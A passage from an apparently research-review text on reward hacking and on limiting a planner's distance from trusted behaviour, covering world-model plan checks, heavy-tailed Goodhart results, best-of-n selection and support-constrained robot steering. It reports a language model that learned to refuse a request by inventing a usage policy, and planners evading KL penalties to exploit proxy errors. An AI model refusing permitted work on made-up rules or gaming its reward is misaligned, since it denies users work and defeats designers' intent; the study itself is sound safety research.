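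The next table shows the success rates of the final plan when the machine could not replan. The third column gives the share of problems that, without the check, an earlier plan solved but the final plan did not.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
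| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, moving a cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| LeWM, moving a cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, two-joint arm | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, pushing a block | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, simple maze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check added only 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time in the two main CEM tests. On Wall, it also had a higher success rate than stopping the search at its best round (0.56) or limiting actions to the range in the training data (0.52). Limiting the range fails when each action is within that range but the model wrongly predicts the result of combining them.

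The last two rows show why designers should not add the check automatically. Where the final plan rarely failed on problems that an earlier plan had solved, the check produced no significant improvement, and success fell in five of six cases. Tian and colleagues recommend first running the plan from every round on about 50 separate problems to see whether a longer search makes the plans worse. This requires a simulator or a safe place to test the machine.

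They also tried to identify false plans from the model's predictions alone, but no measure did so reliably. On Wall, the predicted final state of almost every false plan was as close to the training data as a real camera image would be. This is a problem for any limit based only on how unusual the predicted states are, because the search has already selected plans that appear to reach the goal.

The round-trip check has a similar weakness, since it tests whether a plan's actions and predictions agree with each other. If the delivery robot's map shows an open path through the wall, the predicted positions move north as the robot drives north. The inverse model infers from these positions that the robot drove north, which matches the plan, so route D passes. A longer search may also find false plans that pass the check. Doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered success with the check from 0.76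 to 0.65 on Wall but raised it from 0.79 to 0.82 on the cube task.

### How much failure these limits could remove

A planner may fail because it missed a good plan that the model would have rated highly, even if the model was right about the plan it chose. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates failures that a better search could avoid from failures that the model makes unavoidable. It defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same model, scoring rule and computing budget. Search error is the rest of the original planner's failure rate.

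One better planner is enough to set limits on both quantities, even though no one can test every possible planner. Yin and colleagues changed how CEM samples actions. The original version draws five separate random actions for each model prediction, and these tend to cancel out. Their version draws one action and repeats it five times, so the candidates include larger movements.

Across three world models and three tasks, failures in 1,188 episodes fell from 135 to 61. Search error therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures, or at least 38% at the 95% confidence level. Model error caused failures in at most 5.1% of episodes.

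Search error includes both missed good plans and overrated bad ones, so keeping plans where the world model is reliable would not necessarily remove 55% of failures. In a sample of block-pushing episodes, all the movements planned by the original CEM were already within the range of the training data, so the new version did not succeed by bringing them into that range. The improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated actions but started with smaller movements. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from finding good plans that the original search had missed.

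Overrated plans did more harm to a planner that carries out its single best-scoring candidate. Repeating actions lowered its success on the block-pushing task from 52 to 34 of 96 episodes. In 24 episodes examined, 35.4% of its planned movements were outside the training range, and the median true cost of its plans was 0.535, four times the predicted 0.132. CEM with repeated actions planned movements outside the range only 0.7% of the time. Its final plan is an average of good candidates, which seems to keep extreme movements out.

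How much a limit helps also depends on whether the machine can replan after seeing the results of its actions. With replanning, the round-trip check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 on the cube task but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on Wall. The Wall test stops each search after ten rounds, before CEM's plans start to get worse, and replanning can often make up for a bad first plan.

Yin and colleagues' limit on model error does not apply to methods that use extra knowledge. Their definition excludes planners that use a second learned model, so an inverse model or a set of disagreeing networks might prevent failures that Yin and colleagues classify as unavoidable. No one has published a figure for the share of failures that all these limits together could remove.

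### Predictable plans that defeat the designer's purpose

A planner with a reliable world model can predict what will happen, but not whether the designer would want it. The boat in CoastRunners, for example, could circle its lagoon in a perfectly predictable way. In their 2020 papers, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to write a reward that produces the desired behaviour, and Kidambi and colleagues argue that reward functions need checks and scrutiny whatever the learning method.

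Keeping plans where the world model is reliable may prevent some reward hacking by accident. If no courier has crossed the flower bed, a penalty for uncertainty may keep the delivery robot off it. But this protection disappears once the model learns to predict how the robot drives over flowers, even though the damage is just as bad.

Penalties for uncertainty can also undo a correction to the reward. With the wall on the map, a penalty of 3 for crossing the flower bed put route B ahead of route C, 7 to 6. If the planner also subtracts 2 from B because the model is less certain about it, B falls to 5 and the robot takes C across the flowers again. Each penalty is sensible on its own, but together they make the planner choose a route with a true return of −10.

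## Whether closeness to trusted behaviour holds under strong optimisation

A penalty for departing from a trusted reference policy can keep the robot off the flower bed even when its world model predicts the drive perfectly, because couriers almost never go there. However, most experiments that support such penalties used planners of modest power in situations that the reference policy covered. Supporters expect the penalty to keep working as planners grow stronger, since a policy close to safe behaviour can do little that safe behaviour doesn't. Critics reply that a strong planner will search for the departures that gain the most proxy reward for the smallest penalty, and that some very bad policies incur only a small one.

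### Proxy errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. A quantity has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Extreme values, though rare, are then much more common than under a normal distribution, as with stock market returns.

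Suppose the reference policy earns an average proxy reward of zero, and let p(t) be the chance that it earns more than t. Now raise that chance to c/t, for some fixed c, and change nothing else about the policy's behaviour above or below t. The new policy earns more than t on a share c/t of occasions, so for large t its average proxy reward is at least about c. The KL cost is approximately

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / p(t)].

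With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases. The table uses c = 10 and gives the cost in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| t | How often the new policy earns more than t | KL cost with a heavy tail, p(t) = 1/t³ | KL cost with a light tail, p(t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

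A gain of 10 requires almost no divergence from the reference policy with the heavy tail, but always about 10 nats with the light one. Since c can be any number, the proxy gain has no limit. The true return hardly changes, because the policy almost always behaves like the reference policy. This holds only if the true reward has a light tail, so that the extreme scores come from errors.

The result also holds for a KL penalty on occupancies. A chi-squared penalty is harder to evade, because in the heavy-tailed example the divergence is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and grows with t. The chi-squared penalty fails in the same way only if the tail is so heavy that the proxy's variance is infinite, in which case the correlation guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues has no meaning.

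A cap on the probability ratio, such as a quantilizer's, rules out the construction. In the construction, the new policy makes rewards above t ten million times as likely as the reference policy does at t = 1,000, and ten trillion times as likely at t = 1,000,000. The cap keeps the average overestimate within a fixed multiple of the reference policy's, however hard the planner searches. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same result, a cap still gives a positive true return when errors have heavy tails.

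Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for text written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They then searched for strings of text that this model overrated. A policy that gave the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it could have missed worse ones.

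The penalty can fail even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. If those errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true return without limit. But errors in real reward models probably depend on quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers correctly if they are more than one standard deviation from the average, but its errors on the rest have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers with huge errors, and the average quality of the selected answers falls back to that of the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why optimising a reward model often makes answers worse even though its scores have light tails.

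A proxy with an upper limit, such as a pass-or-fail test, rules out unlimited proxy gains. But limiting the reward can also introduce error. If a stock-trading program's rewards are capped in both directions, it is penalised no more for a huge loss than for one that just reaches the cap.

### Imitations that are uncertain in new situations

The argument from heavy tails assumes that the reference policy is trustworthy. For language models, the reference policy is usually trained to predict what people write, so it only approximates their behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to such an imitation does not ensure staying close to the behaviour of the people it imitates.

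Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitation of them gives it a probability of 0.1%. The KL divergence of the people from the imitation can still be very small, and a planner that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it. Yet the planner's KL divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes the action they never take. Training corrects an imitation mainly for missing things that people do, and much less for allowing things that they don't.

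The paper's main theorem shows how a strong planner could use this leftover probability. It concerns an idealised imitation that considers every computable rule for predicting people's actions, and halves a rule's initial weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any rule that predicts people's past behaviour well.
2. Write a variant that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and from then on carries out a policy with almost the highest possible proxy reward.
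3. The two rules have made identical predictions so far, so no evidence about people can favour one over the other.
4. If the variant needs Δ extra bits, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original rule's weight. After the event, the imitation therefore gives at least that much probability to the reward-maximising policy, and following that policy costs at most Δ bits of KL divergence.

If Δ were 20, for example, the policy would have a probability of about one in a million. The planner could switch to it for the rest of the machine's life and incur a total penalty of only 20 bits, or about 14 nats. The penalty was supposed to prevent this switch, because near-maximal proxy reward is often a sign of a bad policy.

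More data about people hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has never happened becomes harder to describe, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A KL budget too small to let the planner always follow the bad policy would still let it do so sometimes. With a budget of 1 nat in this example, it could switch to the bad policy on about 9% of occasions. A cap on the probability ratio with the same maximum KL divergence would keep the chance of the bad behaviour below three in a million. The ratio cap is therefore much stricter here too, although it cannot eliminate the behaviour.

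Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model, as the imitation. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A small program rated the sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward the more positive they were. The researchers capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

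With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5, preferred ordinary Mixtral's conversations to the agent's in 84.7% of comparisons at 10 nats and 88.7% at 20.

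In longer conversations, the same budget allowed less divergence per word, but silences were still about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that fraction of the conversations Mixtral learned from had a teacher who repeatedly responded to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent's behaviour therefore probably diverged more from that of real people than from the imitation of them.

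The experiment supports the claim that a planner can steer an imitation into simple behaviour unlike a human's while incurring only a small, one-off penalty. It does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than being near-optimal. The theorem is also about a predictor that no computer could run, and the researchers say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

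One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitation of the trusted person. It keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action 30%, 10% and 0%, the imitation gives it 0%. The probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the machine asks a person for help. As long as the correct model of the person is among those kept, the imitation never overstates the chance of an action, so any limit on the machine's distance from the imitation also limits its distance from the person.

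No one knows how to compute such an imitation efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They are reluctant to substitute a handful of separately trained networks where a mistake could be catastrophic. The machine also needs people to answer its requests for help, although the theory shows that these become rare over time.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers can also optimise a proxy without further training. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as under the reference policy, and the KL divergence from that policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a published bound that Wahi cites. For n = 4,096, this is 7.3 nats. Both limits loosen as n grows, so a stronger search can move further from the reference policy.

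Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but the reward model scores it above every good answer. Best-of-n then has a 1% chance of returning a bad answer with 10 samples, 10% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and 98% with 4,096. The reward model still looks accurate on ordinary answers. If it overrates the bad ones by 1 and makes no other errors, its root-mean-square error is only 0.03.

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, cite a general result by Huang and colleagues that the regret of best-of-n can grow roughly in proportion to the reward model's error times the square root of n. Regret is the true return lost relative to a chosen comparison policy. Jain and colleagues prove that adding random noise to each score before picking the highest can stop this growth. They added the noise to protect the privacy of the people whose judgements trained the reward model, but it also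 prevents the search from fully exploiting the model's errors.

As n grows, the noisy method approaches the best policy under a KL penalty whose weight equals the noise scale σ. If the reward model's errors on the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation ε, the average overestimate of the chosen answer approaches ε²/σ. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, it levels off at 1, whereas under ordinary best-of-n it grows without bound.

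Too much noise hides real differences in quality. At the best noise level, the regret with many samples is at most 3ε√C, where C is larger when the reference policy rarely gives the comparison policy's answers. No method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee regret below a twelfth of this bound. The noisy method may need very many samples to approach its limit.

The formula for the overestimate assumes normal errors, which have light tails. If the errors were heavy-tailed with no upper limit, the corresponding average would be infinite. Huang and colleagues' own method uses a chi-squared penalty and is more likely to accept an answer the further its score exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues' analysis of a noisy version doesn't assume normal errors, but it requires rewards within a fixed range.

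In tests, Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answered school mathematics problems, and four reward models chose among 4,096 answers per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Best-of-n with noise | Chi-squared method without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.18 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
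| Gemma (2 billion) | −1.87 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 7.64 | 6.90 | 7.61 |
| Armo (7 billion) | 6.47 | 5.78 | 6.81 |

The noise prevented harm when the reward model was weak but slightly worsened results when it was strong. Across three sets of problems and the same four reward models, ordinary best-of-n lowered accuracy in four of twelve cases, by as much as 12.74%. The chi-squared method raised accuracy in all twelve, beating best-of-n in nine and trailing it by at most 0.16 points in the other three, though many of these differences were within the margin of error.

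### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every leading language model had been trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base model. Published practice has since divided according to the source of the reward. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, training typically keeps the penalty because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy might otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) adds that the penalty helps to stabilise training and preserve fluent text.

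When the reward comes from fixed rules, such as a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem, some developers now leave the penalty out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and explains that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning for language models has moved from preference models to verifiable rewards like these, which allow much longer optimisation. All this evidence comes from published research and open models, so it does not establish what companies do with their strongest closed models.

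The penalty's weak record against reward hacking helps explain why developers drop it. In an early comparison, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the reference policy but did not measurably improve the true score. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

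Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on scores from other language models. They left the penalty out by default because they had not seen it improve performance. One model trained without it learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare the refusal appropriate. On a public test of creative writing, a language-model judge preferred its answers to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

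A KL penalty can delay a collapse without preventing it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a model rewarded for being certain of its answers to programming problems. With a small KL penalty, accuracy peaked at 15.0% and was still 13.0% after 80 training steps. Without the penalty, accuracy was 9.3% after 200 steps. The longer run had more time to deteriorate, so these figures may overstate the penalty's benefit.

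The penalty can also preserve hacks that the reference policy already uses. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made hacks less common among the answers that passed an automatic check. A strong penalty brought the share of hacks back to the base model's level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other conditions, training without a penalty made hacks more common, so the base model's share would have been better. Wahi argues that distance from the reference policy cannot by itself determine how vulnerable a policy is. A small change may concentrate probability on a nearby exploit, while a large one may lead to behaviour that the proxy scores accurately.

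Ackermann and colleagues suggest a different restriction. They argue that hacks often lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change in the answer greatly alters its score. Their method penalises the steepness of the reward during training but lets the policy move far from where it started. It outperformed a KL penalty with learned reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model judges. Their theory does not rule out hacks where the proxy is wrong but changes gradually. It also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model produces discrete words.

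### Capable planners with a fixed proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers the extreme case of a planner that knows its environment completely and maximises a fixed proxy without restriction. Its benchmark is the best policy someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. A highly capable planner with an unrelated goal may do far worse, because it can rearrange the world to suit that goal. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the benchmark and this much worse outcome.

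The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. The number of bits is at least

D / p.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable planner could bring about any particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that compares the safety threshold with the value of pursuing an unrelated goal, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by p because the designer does not know which outcomes the planner will be able to reach, so the proxy must rank a long list of outcomes correctly.

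If the threshold is 0.5, the value for an unrelated goal is about 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, and a set of human judgements can easily be larger. The theorem is alarming only if particular outcomes are much harder to reach or good ones are much rarer, as the paper argues they are. In its example of a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are rough illustrations.

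The proof assumes that the reward depends only on outcomes and that the designer fixes the proxy before the planner learns about its environment. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other and of which outcomes the planner can reach, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but still treats the groups as independent. Real preferences follow broader patterns, so a designer may need less information than the bound implies.

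A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), instead benchmarks the machine's results against what would happen if nobody deployed it and against a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the first is worth 100 and the second 0, a robot that breaks a vase might score 99.9, while one that scores 20 has undone most of what people had built up. This definition separates accidents from catastrophes but does not show how likely either is.

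The earlier paper also proves a result that favours staying close to a reference policy, in this case one that chooses at random among the best policies available to someone with no information. If these policies sometimes differ in true value, any information about the designer's wishes, however little, is enough for some proxy and KL penalty strength to do better than the uninformed policies. The theorem doesn't show how to find that proxy or penalty strength. It also assumes a finite set of outcomes, bounded rewards and an exactly known reference policy, which rules out unbounded heavy-tailed errors and faulty imitation.

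## How much performance a restriction costs and how tight it must be

A tighter limit on a policy's distance from trusted behaviour leaves a planner less room to exploit errors, but it also rules out more of the improvement the planner was meant to find. How much improvement is lost depends partly on what the limit restricts. A distribution limit restricts how far a policy's probabilities may move from those of the reference policy, while a support limit restricts only which actions the policy may use.

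### Limiting probabilities or limiting actions

A support limit forbids a policy from taking any action that has zero probability under the reference policy in the same state, but lets it combine the remaining actions in any proportions. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) explains that such a policy can share the reference policy's support without being skewed by its probabilities. For example, the policy can choose an action that the reference policy takes once in a thousand times as freely as one it takes almost every time.

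Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, illustrate the advantage with driving. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but only some merge onto a highway quickly and safely, while many others hesitate or merge dangerously. A program that learns from recorded driving should imitate people closely at the light and follow only the best of them when merging. A distribution limit with the same strength in every state can't do both.

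An experiment demonstrated this in a maze where the recorded behaviour was careful in narrow hallways and haphazard in wide rooms. Two standard methods with distribution limits copied the haphazard moves and got stuck in the rooms, even with their best settings. With weaker limits, they hit the walls in the hallways. A method that approximates a support limit reached the goal 80% of the time.

Singh and colleagues also prove that when how far a policy must depart from the data varies greatly between states, a distribution limit may allow little safe improvement, even with the best penalty weight. Distribution limits can work well when this variation is small, which they suggest is one reason such limits had outperformed support limits on an older set of tests.

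*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) proves that any finite limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy also keeps a policy within the reference policy's support. But a policy within the support can have an arbitrarily large KL divergence. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has moved and how far. No limit on it, however small, guarantees that a policy stays within the support, because a slight shift can move some actions outside.

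### Steering a frozen policy

Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, tested support limits on a real robot hand. Their method, SCORE, improves a policy by practice in a simulator that may be wrong about contacts and movement. It has four steps:

1. People operate the robot remotely, and a neural network learns from the recordings. This base policy turns the robot's observations and a set of random numbers, called noise, into an action. Different noise can produce different actions.
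2. The researchers freeze the base policy and place it in a simulator built from scans of the real objects.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a second, smaller policy to choose the noise, so that the base policy produces its more successful actions more often.
4. The two policies run together on the real robot without further training.

The strict version, SCORE-DSRL, changes only the noise, using a method from *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), so every action is one the base policy could already produce. The main version also adds a small correction to each action, which can take it slightly outside the base policy's support. This design follows *RFS* (2026), in which Su, Westenbroek and colleagues argue that choosing the noise can change a robot's overall strategy but gives limited fine control. Corrections alone give fine control but have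 limited ability to change the strategy. The theory behind SCORE covers the corrected actions only if the base policy's actions have a margin of safety around them.

Four of the eight tasks were picking up a bottle, a cup, a cube and a credit card. The other four were screwing in a lightbulb, placing a plate in a rack, pouring a ball into a cup and pushing a ball into a goal. The base policies learned from a total of 890 demonstrations. The reward came mainly from the same success test the researchers used for evaluation. The table gives average success rates from 8 to 24 real-world trials per task.

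| Method | Restriction during practice | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | no practice | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | none | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual RL | small corrections only | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE-DSRL | base policy's actions only | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE | base policy's actions plus small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

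Simulated success was often lower than real success because the simulator varied the objects' positions and physical properties more widely. Unrestricted practice made the robot worse than the base policy. In the goal task, it learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only with simulated contacts. Yu and colleagues report on their project page that such forceful movements eventually broke one of the hand's fingers.

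Residual RL differs from SCORE only in that it doesn't choose the noise, so the last three rows show the effect of each part of the method. Corrections alone reached 59.5%, choosing the noise alone reached 79.2%, and both together reached 89.9%. Adding corrections to the strict version raised success from 75% to 100% on the cube and from 65% to 90% on the plate, but made no difference on four of the eight tasks. SCORE also completed tasks 36.8% faster than the base policy, compared with 19.0% for residual RL, which could adjust a slow strategy but not replace it.

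### Penalty strength

The researchers tested whether a better-tuned penalty could match SCORE by training RialTo on the cube task with five penalty strengths. At a strength of 10, the policy collapsed even in simulation. At 100, it learned a dangerous movement far from anything in the demonstrations. At 100,000, it kept the base policy's faults. The best strength, 10,000, produced a policy that succeeded in 60% of real trials, compared with 30% for the base policy and 100% for SCORE.

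This supports the claim that a distribution limit trades improvement against reliable transfer to the real robot, but it overstates the advantage of a support limit. The strict version had a 75% success rate on this task, only three more successes in 20 trials than the best penalty. Residual RL, which Yu and colleagues classify as a distribution limit, reached 80%. SCORE's perfect result came from combining the two kinds of limit.

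Unlike SCORE, RialTo first trains a policy that can read the simulator's exact state, then trains another to imitate it from what the real robot can observe. Some of its failures may have come from this extra step. However, the researchers also added penalties of 14 different strengths to FPO, which starts from the same kind of base policy as SCORE. None of these penalties improved the balance between progress in simulation and success on the robot.

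### How far the noise may move

In practice, a support limit needs tuning even though an action is either in the support or outside it, because the limit depends on which noise the second policy may choose. The noise usually comes from a Gaussian distribution, which gives some probability to every range of values, however extreme. The support can therefore include actions that the base policy produces only from noise that almost never occurred in training.

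A support limit may exclude very little, as an example in the SCORE paper shows. The base policy draws a number from a Gaussian, and only numbers above a certain value earn a reward. A tight distribution limit prevents the new policy from always choosing a rewarded number. A support limit allows this, but only because a Gaussian can produce any number, so the limit excludes none.

Zhang and colleagues address this by training the base policy on noise drawn uniformly from a ball, then restricting the chosen noise to the same ball. Across 40 simulated tasks, their method had the best overall results with one group of settings, although some competing methods had hand-tuned settings. When they used Gaussian noise without a cut-off, the program learned nothing useful. With a cut-off, its performance depended heavily on where they placed it. Their method still inherits any mistakes in the base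 policy, and it learns more slowly than methods that limit the distribution when the data come from experts.

Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, instead limit how far the noise distribution can move from the original. Their method shifts each random draw and limits the average squared size of the shift, which is roughly twice the KL divergence from the original noise. In a simulated running task, another method with looser bounds chose increasingly extreme noise as its performance fell. On a real robot arm, their method raised successful pick-and-place trials from 18 to 33 out of 40, and successful attempts to hang a mug from 11 to 17 out of 20.

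The right limit can vary greatly between policies. *LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) changed the overall size of the noise given to several frozen models. One failed when the noise was more than 5% larger or smaller than usual, while another still worked with noise at a tenth of its usual size. The method therefore keeps the noise close to its usual size. On two real-world tasks where the base policy had failed all ten trials, steering learned in simulation succeeded in six trials on one task and four on the other.

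### What the reference policy covers

Steering can make a policy succeed at a task more often, but only if the policy already succeeds sometimes. In Liu and colleagues' third task, a robot had to pass a cube from one hand to the other, and the base policy never succeeded, even in simulation. They first trained it on 50 new demonstrations, which raised its real-world success to three trials out of ten, and steering then raised it to eight.

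How much performance a support limit sacrifices depends on the range of the base policy's behaviour, which its success rate may not reflect. Yu and colleagues tested this with two sets of demonstrations for the cube task. Both included the same 70 good demonstrations. One added 40 more good grasps, and the other added 40 attempts in which the robot recovered after a miss, a drop or a disturbance. The recovery attempts did not improve the base policy, but they raised the steered policy's success rate from 40% to 100%, because the steered policy could now use the recovery movements.

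Even failed attempts could help a steered policy. One base policy learned from 40 demonstrations on the right side of the table and failed on the left side, as did the policy steered from it. Adding ten clumsy interactions on the left side, none of which ended in a successful grasp, did not improve the base policy but raised the steered policy's success rate from 30% to 64%.

Combining the demonstrations for the bottle, cube and credit card cut the base policy's success on the bottle from 90% to 60%, because it mixed up the grasps. The steered policy still succeeded 100% of the time on the bottle. With the cube in a wider range of positions, the steered policy succeeded 95% of the time, using movements from the other two tasks, compared with 55% for a policy steered from cube demonstrations alone.

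The researchers also tried to steer existing policies towards picking up a carrot, which requires a precise pinch. The bottle policy occasionally made such a pinch when it grasped the bottle's neck. It picked up the carrot 22% of the time when steered towards bottles and 67% of the time when steered towards the carrot. Steering the cup policy towards the carrot failed because that policy did not contain the pinch.

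These results favour broad data over polished data when a support limit will apply. Under a distribution limit, 40 fumbled attempts would pull the new policy towards fumbling, whereas a support limit lets it use the recoveries without copying the fumbles. But broader data also allow more bad behaviour. A policy trained on retries can drop the cube on purpose, and only the reward discourages this.

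### When the reward is wrong

SCORE's guarantee relies on the assumption that "Simulation is a reliable evaluator of real world policies". This means that for any two policies the real robot can carry out, if the first earns at least as much as the second in simulation, it also earns at least as much in reality. The theorems on exploitable world models suggest that this is rarely exactly true.

The cube results appear to be an exception. The strict version did slightly better than the main version in simulation (97.6% versus 96.6%) but worse on the robot (75% versus 100%). Each version had 20 real trials, so the difference on the robot could partly be chance. The overall results suggest that a simulator that ranks most policies correctly may be good enough in practice.

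The guarantee also assumes that the simulator and the real world have the same reward, and that it matches what the designer wants. SCORE therefore addresses errors in the dynamics. A support limit can still prevent some reward hacking. In the plate task, RialTo learned to earn the reward by moving the rack instead of putting the plate in it. A policy limited to the base policy's actions could not do this if the base policy never moved the rack that way.

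The protection disappears if the reference policy occasionally takes the harmful action. No experiment with SCORE tested this case, so the argument rests only on the definitions. If a policy always takes an action that the reference policy takes with probability p, its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/p) and its chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1.

| Probability under the reference policy | Cost under a support limit | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
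|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 9.2 | 9,999 |
| Never | forbidden | infinite | infinite |

If a harmful action has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy, a support limit lets the planner take it every time without penalty. The chi-squared penalty for doing so is 9,999, or about 100 if the planner uses the square root, as Laidlaw and colleagues do.

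On the housing estate, one courier in 1,000 crossed the flower bed and nobody drove through the wall. A support limit therefore excludes route D but allows route C, and the planner takes C on every trip for a true return of −10. That single crossing is good evidence that a robot can drive over the flowers, but not that anyone wants it to. A support limit may therefore be enough when only the dynamics are wrong, but not when the reward is wrong.

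One possible fix is to exclude very rare actions. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that count an action as supported only if its probability exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would exclude the harmful action in the table, but also any useful action that is equally rare, as the carrot pinch might be. The designer again has to choose how tight to make the limit.

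A threshold on single actions can also miss harmful sequences. Suppose couriers turn left at each of ten junctions with probability 0.4, independently of their earlier turns. Each left turn is common, but only about one trip in 10,000 has ten of them. A support limit still allows the planner to choose this route on every trip. The same freedom helps SCORE combine good movements from different demonstrations.

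Distribution limits take rarity into account, but they can prevent much of the possible improvement. The occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, for instance, recovered only 11% of it in the pandemic task. There may also be no penalty strength that ranks good behaviour above both the reference policy and a hack. On the corrected map, the couriers' average predicted return is 5.2, while always taking B earns 7 and always taking C earns 9. The KL divergence from the couriers' behaviour is 2.3 for B and 6.9 for C. With a penalty of λ times the divergence, B ranks above C only if λ exceeds (9 − 7)/(6.9 − 2.3), or about 0.43, and above the couriers' own mixture only if λ is below (7 − 5.2)/2.3, or about 0.78.

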